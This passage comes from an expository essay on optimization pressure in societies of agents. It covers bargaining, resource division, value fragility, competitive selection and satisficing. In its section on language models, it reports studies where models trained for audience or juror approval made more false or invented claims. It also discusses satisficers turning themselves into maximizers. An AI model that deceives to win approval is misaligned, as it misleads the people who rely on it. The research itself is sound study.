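If the group also prefers any gamble that is better for some members and worse for none, it can give everybody a positive weight.

The theorem assumes that the group has consistent preferences over gambles. It doesn't show that bargaining produces them, and a group may have good reasons to lack them. Parents with two children and one toy may prefer tossing a coin to giving the toy to either child. An expected-utility maximizer who cares only about who ends up with the toy never strictly prefers the toss, because a gamble can't be worth more than the better of its two outcomes.

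An outcome is on the Pareto frontier if nobody can improve it for one member without making another worse off. Any outcome that maximizes a weighted sum with positive weights is on the frontier, but an outcome on the frontier doesn't always maximize a weighted sum. Suppose one member of a couple values a holiday in the mountains at 10 and one by the sea at 0, the other values the sea at 10 and the mountains at 0, and both value a city trip at 4. The city trip is on the frontier because either alternative would be worse for one of them. But if the weights add up to 1, the mountains or the sea always scores at least 5 and the city only 4, so no weighted sum favors the city. If the couple can toss a coin between the mountains and the sea, each expects 5, and the city trip is no longer on the frontier. In general, if the agents can mix any two possible outcomes, for instance by drawing lots,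 every outcome on the frontier maximizes some weighted sum.

To act like one agent, the agents must also agree on probabilities. Suppose Anna is 90% sure that it will rain tomorrow, Ben is 90% sure that it won't, and each values a share of a cake at the square root of its size. An equal split is worth 0.71 to each. If Anna gets the whole cake if it rains and Ben gets it otherwise, each expects 0.9, so both prefer the bet. A single agent with one forecast and fixed weights would never choose this bet, because it would divide the cake the same way whatever the weather.

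Finally, the weights have to stay constant. If one party grows stronger and can reopen the deal, the group may pursue one combination of values this year and another the next. Equivalence is therefore an idealization, and existing societies are a long way from it.

Even agents that bargain perfectly would differ from a single agent with narrow values, because their combined objective includes every feature that any party with a positive weight cares about. They would apply no less optimization pressure, though, because they would leave no possible gain unused.

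### Combining and dividing

Agents can also divide their resources and let each pursue its own goal with its share, which may lead to a very different result. Suppose two groups decide how to use 10 hectares of land. One group has 70% of the power and wants as many fruit trees as possible. The other has 30% and wants as much flower meadow as possible for its bees. A visitor cares only about the fruit harvest. The trees need bees to bear fruit, so let the harvest be the area of trees multiplied by the area of meadow.

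| Arrangement | Trees (hectares) | Meadow (hectares) | Harvest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maximize a 70/30 weighted sum | 10 | 0 | 0 |
| Divide the land 70/30 | 7 | 3 | 21 |
| Draw lots for all the land, 70/30 | 10 or 0 | 0 or 10 | 0 |
| Best for the visitor | 5 | 5 | 25 |

In the weighted sum, a hectare of trees always counts for 0.7 and a hectare of meadow for 0.3, so the best plan plants trees on every hectare. Dividing the land gives the visitor 84% of the best possible harvest, even though neither group cares about fruit.

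However, the meadow group would refuse the weighted sum, because a 30% weight doesn't guarantee it any meadow. If it controls 30% of the land, it can have 3 hectares of meadow without any agreement, so it has no reason to sign one that leaves it with none.

Both groups can get something only if the weights are equal. Every way of using all 10 hectares then gives the same weighted sum, including the 70/30 division. That division therefore does maximize a weighted sum, so the equivalence still holds formally, but we can no longer use the sum to predict what the groups will do. What they do depends on what each could keep without an agreement.

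If both groups care only about the expected area, they are also indifferent between dividing the land and drawing lots for it, because they average 7 and 3 hectares either way. But the visitor gets a harvest of 21 if they divide the land and nothing if they draw lots. A society may therefore have no preference between two arrangements that have very different results for an outsider.

Groups can also do better by combining their goals than by dividing resources. *Convergence and Compromise* (2025), an essay from the research organization Forethought, gives the example of one group that cares only about bliss and another that cares mainly about wisdom. They might agree to create a society of people who are both very blissful and very wise, which Forethought calls a hybrid good. Suppose each group owns 50 planets, and a shared planet satisfies each group 90% as well as one devoted to its own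 values. Sharing all 100 planets would then give each group the equivalent of 90 of its own, compared with 50 if they divided them. Someone who values only lives that are both blissful and wise would find nothing of value on the divided planets.

### A universe of office supplies

Dividing resources doesn't help an outside evaluator if every share goes to something the evaluator considers worthless. Carlsmith's example assumes that value fragility is right about single agents, so that an agent with slightly different values is no better for the evaluator than one that wants only paperclips. If many such agents divide the universe, they fill one region with paperclips, another with staples and another with thumbtacks, apart from whatever they need to maintain the arrangement. An evaluator who sees no value in any of these is no better off than with paperclips alone.

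The example shows what follows from value fragility but gives no evidence for it. If each agent's region has some value for the evaluator, the regions together do too.

Dividing resources among many agents helps less than one might hope. Suppose an evaluator adds up the value of what each region contains, and each agent would use a region just as it would use the entire universe. If 100 agents divide the universe equally, the result is worth the average of what each would have made of the whole. In expectation, this is no better than giving everything to one of them at random. The evaluator avoids the risk that the worst agent takes everything but also gives up the chance that the best one does. Division raises the expected value only if the evaluator cares about variety or gains less from each additional unit of the same thing.

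Carlsmith doubts that agents would necessarily divide the universe this way, and considers whether rivals might hold one another back. If each agent can reach only 90% of what it could otherwise achieve, perhaps none will optimize to the extreme that does the damage. But Carlsmith can't think of a compelling example, and adds that an agent's best result always depends on its options, with or without rivals. The meadow group, for example, has only 3 hectares, but it will still plant every square meter with flowers.

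### Respect for others, and the law

Agents may treat one another better than these models assume. One reply to Carlsmith's essay suggests that they could value one another's autonomy. In a multipolar world, each agent has great influence in some places and very little in others. On reflection, agents might approve of this, and each might want the others to shape their own parts of the future and even help protect those parts. They wouldn't need to be mild optimizers, since they could defend these boundaries as vigorously as they pursue anything else. Small differences in values would then do much less harm, because each agent would leave room for values it doesn't share.

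The same reply concedes that respect for autonomy could itself be fragile. Agents who reflect for long enough may reject it, and living among equals may remind them of the principle without making them care about it. The principle also protects only those who have a part of the future to shape. Carlsmith's evaluator has none, and neither do farm animals. A civilization that strictly respects its neighbors' autonomy may even feel obliged to tolerate how those neighbors treat their animals.

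Carlsmith also discusses a related trait, niceness, which means caring to some degree about how things go by another agent's standards. Unlike respect for boundaries, niceness can benefit someone who has no power. But a nice agent may have more urgent priorities. Carlsmith might like to be nice to every ant, for example, but never act on it. The agent also has to understand what the other party wants, without letting its own preferences interfere. And if the other party wants vast resources, a little niceness won't give it much of what it wants.

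In a comment on Carlsmith's essay, Matthew Barnett argues that law and moral norms already protect people with unusual values. He imagines one entirely selfish person facing the rest of the world, which has very different values and is millions or billions of times more powerful. The rest of the world could easily take everything this person owns, but it usually doesn't, and the person can live fairly well on a tiny fraction of the world's resources. Barnett hopes that AI systems with different values would likewise leave humans a sufficient share.

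Another commenter, Owen Cotton-Barratt, suggests that such norms arise because everyone benefits when others behave considerately, so people reward considerate behavior and penalize its absence. If one mind decides everything and its values are slightly wrong, no outside force corrects it. Cotton-Barratt concludes that value may be somewhat fragile rather than extremely fragile, in which case having several agents helps.

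These arguments are most convincing for parties who can make themselves useful or troublesome. Employers need workers, governments need taxpayers, and both have reason to fear unrest. A group that needs nothing from a weaker party, and has nothing to fear from it, has fewer reasons to keep the laws that protect it. Forethought makes a similar point about moral progress. Many oppressed groups improved their position through protests, strikes and persuasion, but chickens can't organize, and people slaughter about 200 million of them a day. Majority rule doesn't solve this problem, and it can create another if the majority bans something that it cares little about but a minority values highly.

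### Values that modest resources can satisfy

Barnett's selfish person is also easy to please. If one party wants only a little and another wants as much as possible, both can get nearly everything they want. In Forethought's example, most people would be happy with a pleasant and free society in the Milky Way, while a smaller group of total utilitarians wants as much well-being as possible. If the majority keeps the Milky Way and the utilitarians get all the other galaxies, each side may consider the result close to ideal.

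In *No Easy Eutopia*, Moorhouse and MacAskill (2025) examine how many moral views are this easy to satisfy. They set the value of human extinction at 0 and the value of the best feasible future, defined as the 99.99th percentile of how well things could go, at 1. They call a future mostly great if it is worth more than 0.5. A view is easygoing if many futures would be mostly great by its standards without serious effort to bring about the best outcomes, and fussy if few would be.

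Many views are fussy because the value of a future depends on several things going right at once. In the simplest model, the value of a future is the product of independent factors, each equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1. With five factors, the average future is worth about 0.03, and three quarters of futures are worth less than 0.034. The future at the 99.9th percentile is worth about 0.48.

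Moorhouse and MacAskill then consider how value depends on resources. If value increases in proportion to resources, a civilization has to use almost everything within reach to come close to the best result. They estimate 20 billion galaxies are reachable, so an ideal society that filled only the Milky Way would achieve one 20-billionth of the best result. The civilization also has to use its resources in very specific ways, because a few uses probably produce far more value per unit than the rest.

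An upper limit on value seems to make things easier, but in most versions it doesn't:

- If the limit applies to the value of the whole universe, humanity's contribution is probably so tiny that value still increases almost in proportion to humanity's resources.
- If it applies to humanity's own contribution, and good and bad things have separate limits, a small amount of bad can spoil the result. Suppose one star system of happy people is enough to get halfway to the limit for good things, and the limit for bad things is equally large. One star system of misery then takes away half of the maximum value, even if the rest of the universe is wonderful.
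- If people subtract the bad from the good before applying the limit, the view becomes easygoing, but Moorhouse and MacAskill find its implications strange. Take a future with a million galaxies of good things and a million galaxies of equally bad things, which is worth no more than extinction. One additional star system of happy people could make it mostly great.

This argument is about which moral views are plausible, but a bargain depends on what the parties want, and many people may want only modest things. Forethought answers that once people are rich enough to satisfy the wants that need few resources, they spend the rest of their wealth on wants that keep growing. These need not be altruistic. Some people might collect galaxies or compete to own the largest works of art. A civilization of easily satisfied people could therefore become much harder to satisfy as it grows richer.

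### What trade can achieve

In *Moral Trade*, Ord describes exchanges between people with different moral views that leave both sides feeling that the world is better or that they have better met their moral obligations. For example, someone who cares about litter might start recycling if a keen recycler promises to stop littering.

Forethought considers trade and compromise the most likely way to reach a mostly great future, if such futures are a narrow target. It would be enough for a minority with as little as one millionth of all power to arrive at the correct moral view and be willing to use most of its resources accordingly. For instance, if most people care little about the welfare of digital minds but could improve it cheaply, the few who care a great deal could pay the others to do so. The same reasoning applies to any evaluator's values, correct or not, as long as somebody with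 power shares them.

Forethought points out that trade can work better between people with different values than between people with similar ones. Suppose Annie and Bob both care most about worship but believe in different gods, while Claudia cares mainly about the environment. No act of worship serves both gods, so Annie and Bob have little to offer each other, and each would gain more from a deal with Claudia. Trade is most useful when the parties want different things, such as different kinds of planet, or when one wants resources soon and the other can wait. Partly overlapping values hinder trade when they lead the parties to want the same resources for incompatible purposes.

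Trade also achieves little when each party wants as much as possible of something very specific. A hybrid good is unlikely to serve both nearly as well as their separate goods would, so each does about as well by keeping its own share. The result then depends mainly on how much each party started with. Forethought roughly guesses that altruists will be about ten times as common among people with such unlimited wants as in the general population.

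The timing of a bargain matters for a similar reason. Nash bargaining, a common model of negotiation, picks the outcome that maximizes the product of the parties' gains over what they would have without an agreement. If people bargained this way today, many might get most of what they want from goods that soon satisfy them. Once they are very rich, only their unlimited wants remain, and a compromise is harder to find.

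Threats could undo much of the benefit. If Bob cares about animals and Alice doesn't, Alice can threaten to mistreat large numbers of them unless Bob hands over resources. Bob loses whether or not he gives in. On many moral views, it takes a lot of good to make up for a little bad, so carrying out even a few threats could be disastrous. If 1% of resources go into carrying out threats, and each unit of harm cancels 50 units of good, the total value falls from 100 to 49. People with good values may also be less willing to make threats, and could lose most of their resources to those who do.

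If people carry out threats on even a small but meaningful scale, Forethought considers a mostly great future likely only on views that subtract the bad from the good before applying a limit to total value, and that don't give the bad much greater weight. If people can prevent threats, trade should be enough for a mostly great future on every view Forethought considers, except those on which value keeps growing in proportion to resources. These conclusions also assume that power isn't concentrated in a few hands. In this argument, dispersing power helps because a larger group is more likely to include someone with the right values, and nobody has to optimize less.

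MacAskill once estimated that, if humanity survives, the expected value of the future is less than 1% of what it could be. These arguments led him to raise his estimate to between 5% and 10%. In *Will morally motivated actors steer us towards a near-best future?*, MacAskill and Moorhouse (2025) still conclude that a near-best future is very unlikely unless people try hard to bring it about.

Published criticism of the two essays seems to be mostly informal. In the *Better Futures Discussion Thread*, one reader accepts that most moral views are fussy but objects that, on the essays' own account, people who aim for the best possible future will probably miss it. The reader would rather improve society step by step and settle for a very good future that is easier to reach and more stable. Another reader complains that the series assumes the future will be good on balance. Moorhouse answered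 that they had set bad futures aside to keep the argument focused, not because such futures are unlikely or unimportant. Moorhouse also thinks that some more hopeful views are "not totally doomed", including the view of someone whose values others can satisfy with few resources and who can satisfy theirs with few resources in return.

Moorhouse also acknowledges that measuring everything against the best feasible future can make a wonderful world look almost worthless. This matters for the comparison with Goodhart's law because a future worth 5% of the best possible one may be far better than the present. The two essays give reasons to expect a society to miss the best outcome, but apart from the discussion of threats, they give much less reason to expect its efforts to leave the world worse than before.

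Forethought's doubts about human agreement are just as important for an evaluator judging a distant civilization. If the best futures are a very narrow target, Forethought considers it implausible that humans would come to share the same values after enough reflection while aliens would not, because the preferences humans have in common are too vague to lead them all to the same future. If humans did agree, the cause would more likely be something that could also persuade aliens, such as better arguments for the correct view. Otherwise, our descendants might end up as far from our values as a civilization that evolved elsewhere. We could still influence our descendants through trade, since people alive today can leave them resources or set up institutions on certain conditions, but we can't make an offer to a civilization we never meet.

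## Competition: strong selection without a strong optimizer

The bargains described so far assume that each party keeps its share of power. But groups grow at different rates, and a small difference that lasts long enough can determine what most of the world looks like, even if nobody wants the result.

Suppose 1 café in 1,000 has hard chairs because its owner found them cheap at an auction. Customers leave a little sooner, so each table serves more of them, and the owner spends the extra profit on new branches with the same chairs. All cafés grow, but the hard-chaired ones grow 1% more per month. The odds that a randomly chosen café has hard chairs are then:

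odds after *t* months = starting odds × 1.01^*t*

The share of cafés with hard chairs is only 0.3% after 100 months and 13% after 500. It passes half after about 700 months and reaches 95% after 1,000. Picking the one café with hard chairs out of the original thousand would have taken 10 bits of optimization pressure. Growth produces almost as much selection in steps of at most 0.014 bits, although no owner ever compared chairs and everyone may prefer soft ones.

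The process needs variation, inheritance and a steady criterion. If every café starts with soft chairs, there are no hard ones to spread. If 1% of the hard-chaired cafés switch to soft chairs each month, the switching cancels the group's growth advantage. And if customers' habits change after 500 months, so that hard chairs slow growth by 1% instead, the share of cafés with hard chairs falls from 13% back to about 1 in 1,000 over the next 500 months.

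### Firms and traders that don't maximize

Economists have long used a similar argument to explain why firms can behave as if they maximized profits even when their managers don't know how to. *Uncertainty, Evolution, and Economic Theory* (Alchian, 1950) imagines thousands of travelers who leave Chicago on roads they choose at random. Only one road has gasoline stations, so soon the only travelers still moving are the ones on that road. They chose it by luck, though an observer might credit them with foresight.

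The argument also applies when managers say they changed nothing. Suppose wages rise and every businessman reports that he has not changed the size of his workforce. Firms that happen to use less labor per machine now have lower costs and survive more often, so the average firm ends up using less labor. Alchian compares imitation to heredity, innovation to mutation, and positive profits to natural selection.

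Alchian argues that a firm survives if it makes a profit, which requires only that it do better than its actual competitors, even if no firm comes close to maximizing profits. This claim is weaker than a common reading of it, which Econlib gives, that the surviving firms are those that came close to maximizing profits by luck or design. *One analogy can hide another* (2009) reports that mainstream economists value Alchian's article as a defense of maximization, while evolutionary economists claim it for their own approach. Competition can also select only among what people have tried. If café owners have tried eight equally common ways of running a café, competition among them can apply at most 3 bits of pressure, however long it lasts.

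Survival can also be pure luck. Alchian borrows an example from the mathematician Émile Borel, in which two million Parisians pair off and toss coins once a second for eight hours a day. Each pair stops when the winner of the first toss loses the lead. After ten years, about a hundred pairs would still be playing. A firm's long life is therefore weak evidence that its habits are good, unless we know how many similar firms started.

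Markets can also produce orderly results without bad firms failing. Gode and Sunder (1993), in *Allocative Efficiency of Markets with Zero-Intelligence Traders*, replaced human traders with programs that made random bids and offers. The programs traded in a double auction, where buyers and sellers can name prices at any time and a trade takes place when a bid meets an offer. The only restriction was a budget constraint that kept programs from buying an item for more than it was worth to them or selling it for less than its cost. This was enough to bring efficiency close to 100%, meaning that the programs achieved nearly all the possible gains from trade.

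A simplified version with one buyer and one seller at a time shows how the constraint does this. Each buyer bids a random amount between $0 and what the item is worth to them, and each seller asks for a random amount between their cost and $100.

| Buyer's value | Seller's cost | Gain from a trade | Chance of a trade per attempt |
|---|---|---|---|
| $90 | $10 | $80 | 40% |
| $55 | $45 | $10 | 2% |
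| $40 | $60 | −$20 | 0% |

The most valuable trades tend to happen first, and harmful ones never happen. If everyone could name any price from $0 to $100, all three pairs would have a 50% chance of trading. The traders are equally mindless in both cases, so the constraint alone accounts for the difference in selection. In a later paper, *What Makes Markets Allocationally Efficient* (1997), Gode and Sunder again trace high efficiency to the market's rules, provided that traders follow them.

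It is unclear how general the finding is. *Allocative Efficiency and Traders' Protection Under Zero Intelligence Behavior* reproduces the results but finds that they depend crucially on a previously unnoticed detail of the auction's rules. The budget constraint could also count as a property of the traders, since a buyer who never overpays already has some sense. And efficiency here includes only the gains of buyers and sellers, so an auction of stolen goods would rate just as well despite the loss to their owners.

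### How poor research methods spread

Science also has rules about who gets to continue. In 2005, the French research agency CNRS hired evolutionary biologists who had 12.5 publications on average. In 2013, the average for new hires was 22. Smaldino and McElreath (2016), in *The natural selection of bad science*, cite these figures as a sign of growing competition and ask what happens to research methods if publications decide careers.

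Their model has 100 laboratories, all of them honest. One in ten of the new hypotheses they test is true, and a laboratory detects a true one 80% of the time. Laboratories differ in effort, *e*, which runs from 1 to 100. More effort means fewer false positives but slower work:

chance of starting a study in each period = 1 − 0.2 log10 *e*

false-positive rate = 0.8 / (1 + 0.2*e*)

Journals publish every positive result on a new hypothesis and no negative ones. In each period, one of the older laboratories closes. The most successful of 10 randomly chosen laboratories then founds a new one, which copies its methods with occasional small random changes. The figures below come from these equations and exclude replications.

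| Effort | False-positive rate | Papers per laboratory in 100 periods | Share of papers that are false |
|---|---|---|---|
| 75 | 5% | 8 | 36% |
| 15 | 20% | 20 | 69% |
| 1 | 67% | 68 | 88% |

The laboratories' effort started at 75 and fell nearly to its minimum over a million periods, although no laboratory decided to be careless. Careless laboratories published more and so had more successors. They even published more true findings, 8 per 100 periods instead of 5, but they also published 60 false ones.

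Smaldino and McElreath then added replication, in which laboratories repeat published studies. A laboratory whose finding failed to replicate lost 100 times what it had gained by publishing it. Even when half of all studies were replications, effort still fell to its minimum, though more slowly. Careful laboratories could do better on average, but the highest scores went to careless laboratories that escaped detection by luck. Because only the top laboratory in each sample founded a new one, these lucky laboratories mattered more than the average.

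Kohrt, Smaldino and colleagues (2023), in *Replication of the natural selection of bad science*, rebuilt the model from its description and confirmed the main results. They also found a programming error in the runs where laboratories could change how often they replicated. After they corrected it, effort still declined. The share of replications rose to nearly 100%, because quick, careless replications were easy to publish, and then fell.

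The model shows that poor methods can spread this way, but not that they have. Smaldino and McElreath collected 44 reviews of statistical power, the chance that a study detects a real effect, covering research from 1960 to 2011. Average power for small effects was only 24% and did not rise in five decades, despite repeated appeals for larger studies. This fits the model, but researchers who knowingly cut corners would produce the same pattern, and Smaldino and McElreath say they can't tell from the evidence how much each explanation contributes. They also note that careers rarely depend on publication counts alone. *Open science and modified funding lotteries* argues that publishing negative results and changing how funders award grants can slow the spread of poor methods.

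### Language models that learn to win an audience

El and Zou (2025), in *Moloch's Bargain*, tested whether audience approval can select for dishonesty in language models. Two models with 8 billion parameters, Qwen and Llama, wrote sales pitches for real products, campaign statements for real candidates and social media posts about real news. Another language model played an audience of 20 people with different personalities, who chose between two versions of each message. El and Zou then trained each writing model on the versions that most of the audience preferred. In the variant shown below, the writing models also learned to predict the audience's comments. A separate model checked 1,024 new messages per task for false or misleading claims.

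| Task | Model | Gain in win rate over untrained model (percentage points) | Misleading or false before training | After training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sales | Qwen | 0.5 | 0.9% | 1.3% |
| Sales | Llama | 5.9 | 2.3% | 2.6% |
| Elections | Qwen | 3.0 | 5.7% | 7.2% |
| Elections | Llama | 4.9 | 5.1% | 6.4% |
| Social media | Qwen | 7.5 | 1.7% | 4.8% |
| Social media | Llama | 2.4 | 7.8% | 5.5% |

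Nobody directly rewarded falsehood, and the prompts told the models to stay truthful. Each comparison applied only 1 bit of selection. In one case, a trained model advertised a watch case as silicone, although the product description did not mention the material. Human readers preferred the trained Llama model's sales pitches in 520 of 925 comparisons, so the gain was not limited to simulated customers.

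The harm was less consistent than the gain. Most messages remained accurate, and Llama's social media posts became more truthful. El and Zou repeated the experiment with an audience described only by traits such as age and income. Misleading sales claims and populist rhetoric increased again, but false claims in the election task did not increase on average. El and Zou acknowledge that real people might know enough to punish invented facts.

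The experiment is also weaker evidence about competition than its title suggests. During training, the two competing messages came from the same model, so a monopolist who wanted approval could have obtained the same result. Wei, Desai and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding and Reducing Misalignment in Persuasion Optimization*, found a similar effect with no rival. Their models played the prosecutor in historical London trials and earned rewards for raising a simulated juror's belief in the defendant's guilt. With a skeptical juror, invented claims rose from about one per case to more than six. Honest methods such as logical argument were also associated with greater success, but the reward did not distinguish honest methods from dishonest ones.

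Competition does not always reward dishonesty, either. In the simulated market of *MemeEconomy* (2026), ten models chose harmful content 14.8 percentage points more often when the task presented their economic survival as at stake. Yet agents that behaved ethically earned more, including in tournaments. If earnings determined which agents multiplied, selection in that market would favor the ethical ones. Whether competition erodes honesty therefore depends on what the particular audience or market rewards.

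### When the values themselves compete

Selection could also change which values have power. *The future of human evolution* (Bostrom, 2004) describes futures in which unguided evolution keeps producing complex and intelligent organization but gradually eliminates every kind of being that we care about. *Technology will destroy human nature* (Sotala, 2012) recounts one of these scenarios, in which people learn to hand all their thinking over to external programs that are not conscious. If those programs do the work better, anyone who insists on thinking for themselves falls behind.

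For example, two civilizations of equal size could each grow 5% per period by reinvesting everything they produce beyond their basic needs. One does so, while the other spends a fifth of this surplus on music and holidays and grows only 4%. After 1,000 periods, the second holds about one part in 14,000 of their combined wealth. This need not hurt it while there is room for both, since its own wealth keeps growing and it has more music than before. The harm begins when the two compete for the same limited resources.

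A single ruler with no rivals could spend a fifth of the surplus on music forever. A society of competing agents, most of whom love music, could end up with less of it than under a ruler who likes it only moderately. Having many agents helped earlier because they covered more features, but that assumed the agents who cared about those features kept their power. Under competition they can lose it, so coverage that is complete at the start can shrink later.

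Bostrom's argument therefore favors concentration. He argues that if evolution leads to such outcomes by default, people can avoid long-term disaster only by taking control of evolution. That would require a singleton, such as a world government, to change which traits help agents survive and multiply. Bostrom sees no strong reason to accept or reject the assumption about the default.

Biological evolution takes many generations to reshape behavior, as Bostrom (2009) points out. With generations of 25 years, a trait with a 1% advantage would take 25,000 years to spread from 0.1% to 95% of a population, and the conditions that favor it would have to last that long. Among firms or computer programs that copy successful designs every month, the same spread could take 83 years.

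### Copying the winner's strategy

One reply is that people with good values don't have to grow more slowly. They can reinvest everything, as their rivals do, and turn to music once the race is over. The AI researcher Paul Christiano has developed this idea, known as the strategy-stealing assumption. It says roughly that agents with good values have no built-in disadvantage because they can copy whatever strategy works for others. Carlsmith's 2025 talk *Can goodness compete?* illustrates it with a utilitarian and a paperclip maximizer who compete for resources. The two can act identically until they have the resources and differ only in what they then make from them.

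If the assumption holds, competition no longer favors one set of final values over another, though it can still waste resources, for example if rivals build huge arsenals that they would all prefer to do without. Carlsmith treats such waste as a separate and easier problem, because everyone loses from it and therefore has a reason to make a binding agreement.

But the assumption can fail. Carlsmith's main example is agents with "locust-like" values, who want only to grow and consume resources as fast as possible. On reaching a new galaxy, locusts might burn all of it to travel 1% faster to the next one. A paperclip maximizer wouldn't want to copy this, because it needs the galaxy for paperclips. An agreement to slow down doesn't help, because fast consumption is what the locusts want.

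Carlsmith also lists less exotic ways that good agents could lose. They may refuse to lie or steal. The most effective strategy may involve suffering or tyranny, so good agents would defeat their own purpose by copying it. They may have to protect fragile human bodies, or may spend resources on making sure their successors share their values. Some values may be easier to spread by persuasion than others. And agents who stop to reflect may lose to agents who don't, even if the winners would have regretted their actions on reflection.

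The reply also depends on the race ending. The music lovers can postpone their concerts for 1,000 periods without losing ground, but if rivals can still take what they have after that, the music lovers start to fall behind as soon as they begin to play. It helps a great deal if defense is easier than attack. A commenter on Carlsmith's talk considers this about 80% likely for conflicts in space and estimates that leaving locusts unchecked would lose about 20% of the future's value. Carlsmith is wary of such confidence. The commenter also mentions that even a small group could be fatal if it could trigger vacuum decay, a hypothetical collapse of the present state of empty space, so every region would need policing.

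Unchecked competition might still leave something of value. Locusts would have to build spaceships and keep learning, and if any sufficiently intelligent mind that models itself is conscious, their world would contain a great deal of consciousness. They might also cooperate, though Carlsmith doubts they would be kind to the weak. Whether something we value survives depends on how closely it is tied to power, and nobody knows how closely consciousness is.

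Preventing the competition is also dangerous. An authority would have to stop people from creating agents with locust-like values, or limit growth, reproduction or settlement in space. Carlsmith fears that such control could become totalitarian or end all experiment and learning, but still concludes that the best futures probably require a good deal of it. Dispersed power is therefore worse than concentrated power only if the central power has reasonably good values and keeps them. A singleton with bad values would eliminate the competition, but also the things that competition threatens, such as music. Even a singleton with good values might have to deal with selection among its own officials, which could favor those who are best at getting promoted.

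### Whether this is Goodhart's law

The spread of hard chairs isn't a Goodhart effect in Manheim and Garrabrant's sense, because no owner used hardness, or even growth, as a proxy for comfort. The spread of the locusts isn't one either, because they get exactly what they want.

In the research model, hiring committees want good scientists but count papers, so the case is an ordinary Goodhart effect. Selecting on paper counts favors low effort, which no committee asked for. In El and Zou's experiment, by contrast, sales are the sellers' actual goal. A false claim departs from what the customers want, but their approval is a proxy only for someone who takes it as a sign that the customers are well informed.

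Competitive success can also become a proxy when people treat it as evidence of merit. A customer may assume that the most common kind of café is the most comfortable. People may likewise trust competition among countries to favor good institutions because liberal democracies have done well. Carlsmith observes that this record covers only about a hundred years and a small part of the possible political strategies. If a harsher system turned out to be more competitive under new conditions, people who had relied on success as a guide would face an extremal Goodhart effect.

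The classification makes little difference to an outsider who judges a civilization only by what it becomes. Selection for fast growth can reduce what the outsider values even if every inhabitant values it too. The inhabitants then have a reason to change course, but any group that does so alone may lose its influence to the others.

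## Satisficing, quantilization and the comparison with a society of moderate agents

Competition can select strongly even when none of the competitors tries very hard. But people who expect a society to do less damage than a lone maximizer often point out that most of its members stop once results are good enough. AI researchers have studied this behavior in single agents as mild optimization. In an example from the wiki entry *Mild optimization*, a mild optimizer asked to paint one car pink does so and stops, while a maximizer might go on to fill galaxies with pink cars. Neth suggests that the harm from maximizing proxies poses a problem for applying decision theory, whose standard advice is to maximize.

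### Accepting what is good enough

Traditional economics assumed that people compare all their options and pick the best. Simon, in *A Behavioral Model of Rational Choice* (1955), saw no evidence that people can do this in complex situations. He proposed a simpler rule, now called satisficing, in which a person accepts any option that reaches a set threshold. For example, someone selling a house might regard any price above $15,000 as satisfactory.

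Simon answered the objection that a rational seller would prefer $25,000 to $16,000 by noting that offers may arrive one at a time, so the seller has to respond to each before seeing the next. The rule can also save a great deal of thought. When Simon tried a similar procedure on two chess positions, it reduced about 10^24 possible sequences of sixteen moves to fewer than 100.

How strongly a satisficer optimizes depends on its threshold. If one offer in four exceeds $15,000, a seller who takes the first offer above that price gets a random one from the top quarter, which amounts to 2 bits of optimization pressure. If he holds out for a price that only one buyer in a million would pay, he is still satisficing, but the pressure rises to about 20 bits.

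The threshold also doesn't determine which acceptable option the agent takes. Simon notes that the procedure guarantees neither that a satisfactory option exists nor that there is only one. If the machine's threshold is one pink car, painting one car meets it, and so does painting every car in the city.

Armstrong argues in *Satisficers want to become maximisers* that becoming a maximizer is an acceptable option for a satisficer. A maximizer achieves at least as much expected utility as a satisficer with the same utility function, unless others punish it for being a maximizer. So a satisficer that could reach its threshold could also do so by turning itself into a maximizer. For an agent that can rewrite its own program, this may be easier than working out a complicated plan.

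In a comment on the post, a reader describes a case where a satisficer can reach its threshold only by becoming a maximizer. Sally wants an expected 9 paperclips and appears on a game show that starts with a coin toss. If she loses, she gets 8. If she wins, the host offers her 9, and if she refuses, she gets 10. As a satisficer she would accept the 9, so before the toss she expects only 8.5. She therefore turns herself into a maximizer, who would refuse the 9 to get 10, which raises her expectation to 9. Another reader points out that Sally needn't rewrite herself if she chooses a complete plan in advance. But the only plan that reaches her threshold is to refuse the 9, so she still behaves like a maximizer.

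A satisficer's behavior depends heavily on what it satisfices. Armstrong's agent looks at the expected number of paperclips, so it would accept a one in 10^100 chance of winning 10^101 paperclips, which gives an expected number of 10. An agent that gives no weight to paperclips beyond the ninth would reject this gamble. However, Armstrong classifies this second agent as a maximizer with bounded utility and warns that it might obsessively count the paperclips it already has, since it always gains a little from being more certain. *Agents that don't become maximisers* later identified a category of agents that generally don't seem to turn themselves into maximizers. These agents maximize some function of expected utility instead of expected utility itself. For example, an agent that wants the expected number of paperclips to be as close to 9 as possible would miss its target if it became a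 maximizer.

In another exchange under Armstrong's post, a reader argued that the more things an agent wants enough of, the harder it is for the agent to neglect the things it leaves out, because they are more likely to depend on something it does want. Armstrong answered that having a threshold for each thing is equivalent to having a single threshold on the smallest surplus. This is correct, but the combined threshold still covers more features than any separate one.

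An outcome that every member of a group must find acceptable can be much harder to reach than one that only a single member must accept. Suppose ten relatives must all accept a holiday plan, and each independently rejects half of the available plans. On average, only one plan in 1,024 passes, so the group applies 10 bits of selection pressure even though each relative applies only one.

### Choosing at random from the top fraction

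Jessica Taylor proposed a rule that also specifies how to choose among the acceptable options. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), where Taylor worked, described it as a formalization of satisficing in its announcement, *New paper*. An agent that follows the rule, called a quantilizer, starts from a trusted base distribution, such as the actions people might take, weighted by how likely people are to take them. It ranks these actions by expected utility and picks at random from the top fraction *q*. The seller who takes the first offer from the top quarter is a quantilizer with *q* = 0.25.

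*Embedded Agency* (2019) compares this to picking an apple from a large heap that contains one rotten apple. A random pick is very likely safe, even if nobody has inspected the apples. Someone who optimizes as hard as possible might end up choosing only among bad ones.

Suppose farmers in a district clear their fields by many different methods, and one clearance in 1,000 starts a fire that costs the neighbors $100,000. The expected cost to the neighbors is $100 per clearance. If a farmer picks at random from the cheapest tenth of these methods, at worst all the dangerous ones are in that tenth. Then one clearance in 100 starts a fire, and the expected cost rises to $1,000. A farmer who always uses the cheapest method might start a fire every time, at an expected cost of $100,000.

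The general proof is almost as short. Let *D*(*a*) be the probability of action *a* in the base distribution and *Q*(*a*) its probability under the quantilizer. The quantilizer keeps a fraction *q* of the base distribution and scales it up to a total of 1, so no action becomes more than 1/*q* times as likely:

*Q*(*a*) ≤ *D*(*a*)/*q*

Now let *c*(*a*) be any cost that is never negative. Multiplying both sides by *c*(*a*) and adding up all actions gives:

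expected cost under the quantilizer ≤ (1/*q*) × expected cost under the base distribution

With *q* = 0.1, the expected cost rises at most tenfold, and with *q* = 0.01 at most a hundredfold. The agent doesn't need to know what the cost is, or even that it exists.

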